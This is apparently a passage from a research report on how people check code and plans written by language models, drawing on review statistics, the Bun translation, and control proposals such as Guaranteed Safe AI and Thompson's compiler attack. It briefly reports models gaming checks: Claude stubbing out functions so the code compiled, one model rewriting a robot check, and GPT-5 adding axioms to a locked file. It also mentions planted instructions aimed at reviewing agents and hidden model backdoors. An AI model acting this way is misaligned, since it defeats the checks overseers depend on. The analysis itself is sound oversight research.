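Ordinary postconditions don't limit running time. A program that tried every ordering of a list until it found a sorted one would satisfy both clauses of the sorting specification, but ten numbers have more than 3.6 million orderings. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. On the competition's tests, six of these programs passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. People can specify a limit on the number of steps, but then the model also has to prove that the program stays within it.

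Ma and colleagues also applied their method to 266 larger tasks, and 22 of them had no suitable specification in any of the three systems. Most of the 22 only renamed or moved code, which matters to the people who maintain it but cannot be expressed as a condition on inputs and outputs. Others changed internal data structures or side effects.

A proof about new code also relies on assumptions about the old code it calls. Ma and colleagues wrote these assumptions down as axioms and tested them on many inputs, because proving them would have meant verifying much of each project. If an axiom is wrong, the proof may be worthless. Sometimes the specification is clear but nobody can prove that a program meets it. One CLEVER problem involves the Collatz sequence, in which each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds 1. Mathematicians believe that the sequence always reaches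 1, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can yet prove that a program that follows the sequence to its end will always stop.

Many requests, such as finding the dogs in a photograph, have no definition that can be written down. The best substitute is a collection of photographs that people have labelled. A program can be tested on those photographs, but it cannot be proved correct on new ones.

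## Whether people inspect the code that models write for them

Most programs have no formal specification, so nobody can prove them correct, and people usually check them by reading the code. Programmers do much of this reading through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it into the main version.

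Code review was imperfect long before models wrote code. In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus traces it to the formal inspections that IBM described in 1976, which took up to 3% of a project's effort. Teams later settled on quick comments by one or two people on small changes. According to research at Microsoft that Monperrus cites, these comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and one paper concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Another study linked wider review to fewer defects after release, but teams that review more code may also take more of the other steps that prevent defects.

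### Experiments on confidence and attention

The early experiments used assistants that suggested code as a programmer worked. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks and let only some of them use an assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes the experiment as five tasks in three languages. It also cites another team's finding of only 10% more security bugs when people wrote C with an assistant.

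The assistants of 2022 were much weaker than current ones, so these experiments no longer indicate how much insecure code people produce. The finding on confidence may be less outdated because it is about people. It describes users who become less careful when code looks plausible, which is a worse problem when the code is longer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers, so that a classifier (a trained model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous) decides instead. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was that users approved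 97% of the permission prompts.

That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands were probably harmless. The test is better evidence. According to an account on the developer site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

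Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The comparison also depends on how many safe commands the classifier blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, a person who misses 19 of 20 dangerous commands late in a session provides almost no protection, which is a serious weakness in a tool runtime that relies on an employee to confirm commands.

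Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different, not because the plan was dangerous, so this rate does not measure the same thing as the rejection rate for individual prompts. Still, a plan is short, appears rarely and concerns a choice on which the user has an opinion. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex.

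### A company that doubled its pull requests

For ordinary work, the most detailed records come from a mid-sized software company. Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical head set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had commercial coding tools with no spending limit, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

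| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, and because more developers were active, total pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

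These records cannot show whether a reviewer who approved a change without commenting read it carefully, or whether the developer who submitted it had already read the model's code. A comment implies some reading and the absence of any review implies little, so a colleague probably read between 21% and 68% of changes.

The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change also fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once review has become lenient. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes, and none of the measures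 captures outages or code that will be hard to maintain in a year. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same analysis, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones.

When people did review AI-written changes, they do not seem to have been careless. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, though they needed no more rounds of revision. So the company saved time mainly by leaving people out of some reviews.

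A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton also found a backlog in code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that developers with AI produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, while the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The study found no statistically significant increase in finished software.

### Agent-written changes on GitHub

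GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, allows researchers to compare agents with people across thousands of projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review at all on 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents. That sounds like neglect, but projects differ a great deal in how much they review anything. In the projects where the researchers could compare both kinds of author, agents' work was slightly more likely to get a review than people's. The following shares come from their counts:

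| In the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Received any review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people took part | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human comments that were instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People therefore took part about equally often in pull requests written by agents and by people, roughly three out of ten, but the kind of participation differed. A quarter of the human comments on agents' work told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check. The category of genuine human review is also broad, since it includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Most changes in these projects got no recorded human review, even when a person had written them.

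*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and counts formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got such a review. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 points lower, but a minority of prolific contributors accounts for this gap, which disappears when every contributor counts equally. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", who run many agents, and was 40% among projects that were active throughout, compared with roughly 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. Human comments per thousand lines also declined.

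Several studies looked at speed, with results that seem to conflict:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, even though those from four of the five agents drew more comments. OpenAI's Codex agent was the fastest, possibly because people give it simpler tasks.
- Zhong and colleagues, whose analysis of 278,790 review conversations *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code.
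- *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that projects closed most pull requests by people working with AI without any explicit review. Contributors who had written little of the project got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI.

Averages like these mix easy and hard tasks, a problem He and colleagues partly avoided by comparing each developer with themselves. The last of the three results is the most worrying, because the people who know a project least are the least able to notice when a model has misunderstood it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most in whether a project merged the change, for both agents and people.

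### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The original had 535,496 lines. Over 11 days in May 2026, one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the resulting change added 1,009,272 lines.

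Someone reading the final version as it appeared over eleven days would have had to read more than one line per second without sleeping. At ten seconds a line, the reading would take about 2,800 hours, or 350 eight-hour days, not counting any comparison with the Zig original. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code could have done the translation by hand in about a year.

So he organised other checks. Two further copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner spent about three hours preparing rules for the translation, watched the output for most of the 11 days, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions and left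 the models to fix the code. At one stage, Claude was making the code compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty stubs, and adding long comments to excuse workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

The last check was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it did not depend on the language Bun was written in. All tests had to pass on six platforms, and Sumner verified that none had been skipped.

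The translation still broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, all since fixed, while the new version repaired 128 older bugs. In one case, a line in Zig checked a condition and, as part of the check, added a file to a list. The Rust line looks almost the same, but Rust removes that type of check from the version that users receive, so the program stopped adding the file. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved the change.

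Reading the code might have caught another bug. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the translated code set the block size to 64. A plain English comment above the line marked this value as a "stand-in" until a later phase of the work. The value stayed in the merged code, which was a million lines long, and cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

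Bun was also unusually easy to check this way, because the old version defined the right behaviour of every function and the tests already existed. A company that asks a model for a new feature has no earlier version of that feature and no existing tests for it.

### What developers say they do

Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell products meant to address the problem. The best known is the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 and reports that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, while only 48% always check it before adding it to a project. The 96% are everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trust such code, including people who somewhat agreed. The 48% are those who "completely agree" that they always check it, so the other 52%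 include people who check nearly always. It is fairer to conclude that about half of developers admit to sometimes skipping the check. Of those surveyed, 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27% said it takes less.

Surveys by two other vendors had similar results. Most teams surveyed by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, said they often ship AI code without checking it line by line, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026). TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of teams in a survey by TestMu AI, a testing company, had merged AI code that they did not fully understand.

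Surveys by organizations that don't sell testing products report less dramatic results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), an academic survey of 239 practitioners, found that most trusted an AI-written pull request less at first and paid more attention to its size and to the expertise of the person who had prompted the model. But they reported much the same range of checks as for a colleague's code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe, and 82% said that staff still check most or all AI code by hand, according to Inc. Russia.

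These answers and New Relic's can both be true because "checking" can mean different things. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said that they grasp only the general intention of AI code and not the details, another 11% mainly check that it runs and passes the tests, and only 26% were confident that they understand it as well as code written by a person. Someone can honestly report having reviewed a change after forming only a rough idea of it. A rough idea is not enough to catch the silent errors described in earlier sections, such as a wrong join or a dropped condition, because a program with one of these errors usually still matches the general intention.

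These are all self-reports, and people tend to overstate their diligence. The company records, where a third of pull requests had no human review, are better evidence of what happens when the volume doubles.

### People who cannot program

An analyst who can't read code has a harder time checking a spreadsheet formula or script that a model writes for her. Suppose she wants the average sales of three branches, and the column contains 10, 20 and an empty cell. The spreadsheet function `AVERAGE` skips empty cells, so the formula returns 15. If the cell is empty because the branch sold nothing, the right answer is 10. The formula is conventional, so even an experienced reader would need to know what the empty cell means to spot the error.

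She does know, or can find out, so a useful aid would raise that question. The system could report that it averaged two cells out of three, or prompt her to say whether an empty cell means no sales. It could also run the formula on a few rows whose answers she can work out herself. As with aids for checking database queries, an explanation written by the model may hide the error, whereas a cell count produced by ordinary software does not.

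The trial on a small example is probably the most dependable of these, because she doesn't need to understand anything the model wrote. It works only if the example includes the awkward case, a branch with incomplete figures. If she tried only three branches with complete figures, she would get the right average and might wrongly trust the result on the full data, just as a wrong query can happen to return the right result on a benchmark database.

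### Keeping a human reader

To protect human review, He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for its coverage and depth alongside targets for output, decide in advance which changes may go in without a human reader, and keep track of code that nobody has read. *Plausible Is Not Enough* suggests experiments with notes on where a change came from, statements of who takes responsibility for it, and tests that a person has validated. Smaller changes would help too, since the respondents to that survey treat size as a warning sign. But at the company whose output doubled, the median change grew by about three-quarters.

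The case for having people read the code is that they know things it does not contain, such as the meaning of an empty cell, and that somebody who has read it can repair it when it fails. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people still exercise judgement when what they are reviewing is short and concerns a real choice. This favours asking a person to approve one page of intentions rather than 200 single steps, though approving a plan does not ensure that the code follows it.

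Reviewers who read only some of the changes can also learn more by choosing them at random. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious fault, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the changes contain a fault of the kind she would notice (if 5% did, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%). This measures how well the rest of the process works, and the amount of reading stays the same however much code the models write. It does not find the faulty changes outside the sample. With 1,000 changes a month, a fault rate just under 5% would leave nearly 50 faulty changes in place.

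Most of the evidence against compulsory review concerns the delay and work it adds, and how it deteriorates under pressure. Chen and Stratton found that it lengthens the queue, and 45% of LeadDev's respondents called it the main obstacle to releasing software on time. The extra work often falls on people who don't benefit from it. Sebastian Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts by developers about "AI slop", and The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over "AI slop"* summarises their complaint as a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals gain speed while reviewers and volunteer maintainers are left with more work. The researchers searched for threads that used the term, so the posts come from critics. Requiring human approval for every change does not give reviewers more time to read, and a reviewer with twice the work can comply by approving twice as much without comment.

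### Replacing the reader with tests and other models

Monperrus draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. He argues that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team. He considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it, because the reviewers become a bottleneck and turn into "rubber-stamps". He proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people see a summary. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

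Some of the newer evidence supports Monperrus. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review replaced part of human review without a visible jump in reverted changes. Sumner's reviewing agents caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. Monperrus is also right that AI review should be compared with human review as it is, which is often a quick look by a busy person.

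His evidence is weaker than his title suggests. Much of it concerns how well agents fix bugs on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, but fixing a reported bug is a different skill from noticing an unreported one. He calls agents' reviews deterministic, but a model may well review the same change differently a second time. A controlled comparison of agents and people on known defects would test his first claim. He lists this as future work and concedes that without it claims on either side "rest on proxy evidence".

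He answers several objections, with varying success:

- A model may approve a faulty change where an unsure person would speak up. He proposes several independent agents that must agree, and training that teaches reviewers to abstain.
- A model may overlook the kinds of mistake that it also tends to make. He would use different or specialised models for security, but lists it as an open question whether models share blind spots. This is already a practical matter, because 47% of LeadDev's respondents said that their companies have agents check code that the same systems wrote.
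- A hostile contributor may hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a name. He acknowledges that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers do not have this weakness.
- Someone has to judge whether a change fits the system's overall design. He replies that pull-request review seldom did this anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the better place for it.

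Other results suggest caution about machine reviewers. A model that checked database queries accepted many wrong ones. In the TestMu AI survey, teams that used a second model as judge were more likely to ship code they did not understand (29% against 15%). Such teams may rely on models more in general, though, and code that nobody understands can still work. New Relic reports almost twice as many critical faults in operation from AI code as from human code that colleagues had reviewed, but it sells the monitoring that finds them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. Projects merged pull requests that Copilot had reviewed at a rate about 4% higher than others, but the rate was 21.5% lower when a bot had written the code, so machine review evidently did not make maintainers ready to accept machine-written code.

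An advantage of tests is that ordinary software runs them and gets the same result each time, but their value depends on who wrote them. Bun's tests were older than the translated code, so the translating model could not shape them to fit its mistakes. When a model writes both a feature and its tests, it can build the same misreading of the request into both, and a model rewarded for passing tests may write a lookup table of the expected results. A formal proof avoids this second problem but still depends on the specification. A reasonable minimum is for a person to read the tests, which are usually easier to judge than the code because each one pairs an input with the expected result.

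Monperrus proposes a scheme in which people would step in when a change crosses a fixed risk threshold or when the agents report that they are uncertain. The threshold is a written rule that anyone can inspect, such as a requirement that a person approve any change to the payment code. The second trigger depends on a trained model's judgement of its own uncertainty, so the agents partly decide when people step in. If the agents misread a request and agree with one another, they report no uncertainty, and no one looks at the change unless a written rule or a random sample selects it.

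## Arguments that the division restores control, and that it moves the opacity

Whether the division of labour gives people back control depends partly on when the model stops working. Suppose an insurer wants to pay small claims automatically. A language model could write this program for it:

```python
def decide(claim):
    if claim.amount < 500 and claim.has_receipt:
        return "pay"
    return "send to a person"
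```

Once the insurer has checked it, the program can handle claims for a year without the model. The model could also write this:

```python
def decide(claim):
    return ask_model("Pay this claim, or send it to a person?", claim)
```

This version is just as easy to read but contains no rule for deciding claims. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) gives a similar example, a single line of code that prompts a language model for "a random fluffy mammal" and stores the reply.

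The insurer's first version is a finished program, because the model's work ends before the program runs. The other version is a live system, which calls the model again each time it runs. An agent is also a live system, since the model reads each result and writes the next artifact. The arguments about control are stronger for one kind of system than for the other, although people say that the model "writes code" in both cases.

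### Controls at the boundaries

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case that people can control a system whose parts they do not understand. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent and that general ability could come from many AI services. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong, *AI Services (CAIS)*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

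Drexler expected the services themselves to remain opaque. He thought that people could still control them at their boundaries, for several reasons:

- A component cannot pass on information that it never received, however it encodes its messages.
- A system developed for one task will lack abilities far from that task. A translation system, for example, will not be able to steer a vehicle.
- Pressure to save time and computing power discourages work that is irrelevant to the task.
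- People can monitor which services a system requests. A food production system would normally ask for help with cooking and delivery, so a request about synthesising a nerve poison would be a warning sign.

Language models have weakened the point about missing abilities. Drexler revisited the report in 2023, in a review also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. He also concedes that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour. He still thinks systems with opaque parts can be controlled.

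His point about information is stronger, though it applies only to what a model could not have learned in training. The insurer's model cannot reveal a medical record it never received, but it may have learned a great deal about fraud in training. Limits on access work equally well for finished programs and live systems, because they do not depend on how the system makes its decisions.

A system built from bounded components is not necessarily bounded itself. Drexler acknowledged that some combinations of stable components could behave in unexpected ways, and hoped that developers would notice and avoid such designs.

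### Fewer opaque parts

The AI safety company Conjecture wanted to reduce the number of opaque parts. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. It proposes building AI from simpler components, using as little Magic as possible and recording where it occurs. The model for this was the programming language Rust, in which the keyword `unsafe` marks sections of a program that lack the usual guarantees. Conjecture also wanted its systems to solve problems as people do and to stay at roughly human ability, because people have long experience of how human abilities go wrong.

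Conjecture kept the technical details private, but Leahy and Alfour, who both worked there, later described a design close to the kind this report covers. They were inspired by Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, called skills, instead of acting in the game directly. Later skills can reuse earlier ones, so the system's abilities grow as readable code while the model's weights stay the same.

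Leahy and Alfour want people to check such code before it runs, while it runs, and afterwards from a record of what it did. Checking a finished program beforehand can cover everything it will do. In a live system, the model has not yet written its replies, so reading `ask_model` in advance reveals almost nothing.

They also argue that ordinary code makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If a social network's ranking program contained a line that made members of an ethnic minority 10% less popular, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. When a neural network does the ranking, the company can blame "The Algorithm". If a model wrote the finished program, the court could still find the line, but it would then need to know who approved it. At the company that doubled its pull requests, nearly a third of them had no human reviewer.

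Readable code also becomes disorderly as it accumulates. Voyager wrote sensible skills such as `craftChest`, but also narrow ones such as `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. Leahy and Alfour think the main problem in scaling the approach is keeping such a collection orderly.

Critics doubted that the resulting systems would be safer. One reader of the 2023 proposal objected that people do not know how to build corporations that behave well. Kristian Freed, in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023), asked why a system artificially kept at human level would be safer than any other opaque model. He cited an interview in which Leahy agreed that someone could make such a system superhuman by changing a few settings, and that it would then no longer be safe. The protection would therefore depend on who controls the settings. The idea was never fully tested, and in March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture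 was closing.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a stricter demand in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An explanation added to an opaque model, she argued, cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and drop the model. She also disputed the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in three cases and no arrest otherwise:

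- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

Rudin was writing about models that make predictions, but her test, whether people can follow the thing that makes the decision, also applies when models write programs. The insurer's finished program passes, regardless of who or what wrote it. The live version fails even if the model gives a reason for each decision, because Rudin's objection to added explanations applies to those reasons too. Her argument is less useful where nobody can write the rule down, as with finding dogs in photographs.

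### Guarantees about the whole system

A more ambitious proposal would leave the model opaque and prove properties of the system that contains it. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability of harm, and either result holds as long as the world model is accurate.

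For a robot arm, the specification might be that the arm never hits a person at more than a certain speed. The world model would include how fast people move and how long the sensors take to detect them. If someone ran faster than the world model allows, the proof would still be valid but would no longer apply to that factory.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles. But that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

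The guarantee covers the AI together with the software and hardware around it, so in principle it can apply to a live system if something checks every action. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, put £59 million into a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. Since 2024 models have become much better at proving that programs meet their specifications. Writing the world model and the specification is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally. They also count the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the basic reasons why AI is dangerous, and their proposal has to close that gap too.

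### What the artifact leaves out

The main counterargument is that dividing the work moves the opacity into the writing of the artifact. Even Fu and colleagues, who favour code as the medium for agents, accept in their survey of agent harnesses that human intent and a model's internal reasoning are not code, and that code makes only "selected aspects" of them open to inspection. In these systems, the model usually chooses which aspects.

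A reader of the insurer's finished program can tell exactly which claims it will pay, but not why the model set the limit at 500 or left out a check for repeated claims. A customer who splits a claim for 2,000 into five claims of 400, each with a receipt, will receive the full amount. Nothing in the code points to this problem. To find it, the reader has to think about how customers might behave, as she would have had to if she had written the program herself.

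The reader has less need to know the model's reasons if she can judge the rule on its merits, as she could with the vegetables in PAL's program. If she can't, she would need those reasons, which the program does not contain.

The problem grows when the writer is more capable than the reader. A chess move is readable, since anyone who knows the rules can see what it does to the board, but a strong chess program can play moves whose purpose an expert does not understand. Conjecture wanted to avoid this by building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", but accepted that this would be slower. It compared AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with the much weaker Deep Blue, which had needed a great deal of specialised human work.

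Readers can cope with a more capable writer when checking is easier than creating, which is often true of proofs, as Freed points out. An ordinary chess player can check a program's prediction of checkmate in three moves by working through the possible replies, but has nothing definite to check when the program only rates its position as slightly better. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a program sorts a list, but no procedure can confirm that the insurer's rule is fair to customers who lose their receipts.

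### Thompson's compiler

The classic warning about relying on readable text came from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerns the compiler, which turns source code into a binary file for the machine to run. His attack takes four steps:

1. Thompson changes the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the Unix `login` program, it adds a secret password that always works. The source code of `login` remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the trick.
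2. He adds another trick. When the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both tricks into the result.
3. He compiles this version once and installs the binary.
4. He restores the compiler's original source code. Whenever someone compiles the clean source with the installed binary, both tricks go into the new binary.

After that, a person could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong, but the secret password would still work. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from tools they cannot trust.

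Thompson's lesson applies to the executor, because his compiler inserted a backdoor that was absent from the source code. When a language model writes a program for an ordinary Python interpreter, the executor is trustworthy and the doubt is about the model. Reading the program helps in that case, because the interpreter will run it as written. The main difficulty is understanding the program well enough.

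A compiler is also easier to check than a language model, because its task is exactly defined. The binary must behave as the source code specifies. David Wheeler used this in a 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect has not been tampered with and compilation is repeatable, this second binary should match the suspect's own binary bit for bit. Two language models asked to write the insurer's program would probably choose different rules, but because a request in ordinary language has no single right translation, the difference would not show that either model was untrustworthy.

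Thompson's warning applies fully to a live system because the model is part of the executor. The line containing `ask_model` is as clean as the source code of `login`, but the behaviour comes from something outside the text. The warning also applies when a model can alter the software that checks it. One model rewrote a robot tool's check so that it would accept a shirt, and GPT-5 added axioms to a file that should have been locked.

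Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can give a model a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger. In the live version of the insurer's system, a customer who knew the trigger could put it in a claim. In the finished version the model never reads a claim, so the trigger works only if the model wrote it into the program, where a reader has some chance of finding it.

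### Controlling what nobody can see inside

One reply to the relocation argument is that people already control things they cannot see inside. Programmers rely on compilers they have never read, and managers rely on colleagues whose minds they cannot inspect. But trust in compilers rests on an exact definition of their task and decades of use. Trust in colleagues, as Freed points out, rests on long experience of what individuals can do and on institutions that limit the damage. Language models have a much shorter record, and new versions replace old ones quickly. Thousands of companies can also use the same model, so one blind spot can cause the same mistake in all of them. Control without transparency is therefore possible, but people still have to build up the experience with language models that makes it work.

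Another reply is that people who distrust the model can check the code or plan themselves by reading it, testing it, having a rival company's model look for faults in it, or requiring a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the arithmetic of combining safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one fault in 100 and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. Two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same faults, so the second adds much less. Proof checkers and people don't share the model's training, although a person may find the same plausible mistake convincing.

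Checks of this kind take far less work per decision for a finished program than for a live system. Suppose two employees spend a total of 80 hours examining the insurer's program, which then decides 100,000 claims. If they spread the same hours over 100,000 separate decisions by a live system, they would have less than three seconds for each. In practice, software has to do most of the checking of a live system, and people can examine only a sample of its decisions.

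The strongest reply in both cases is that limits on effects, such as the shop's daily cap on refunds, work whatever the model's reasons. But wrong payments below the cap still go through, and someone with authority over the system can raise the cap, which was Freed's worry about Conjecture's restrictions.

The hidden causes of a model's output also matter more in a live system because they will shape its next decision too. Approving one output is therefore only weak evidence that the next will be acceptable. A finished program stays the same whatever led the model to write it, and people can study it for as long as they like.

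### Turning live systems into finished programs

Having the model write down what it has learned can remove some of the opacity. Leahy and Alfour proposed a command called `reify` for their programming language, CTAC, which would turn a record of the model's recent work into a reusable program. *ACE-CaP-0* did something similar by freezing its robot programs and running them without a model.

Freezing a program makes it less reliable when situations vary. In the robot tests by Ge and colleagues, programs written in advance succeeded less than half as often as a model that decided after each step. The insurer's finished program handles this by sending anything outside its rule to a person. The insurer could instead send those claims to a model that can recommend a payment but not make one, and count how many go there. If 5% do, the written rule decides the other 95%, and anyone who can read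 the program can check how. If most do, the insurer is mostly running a live system, and the program decides only the remaining claims.
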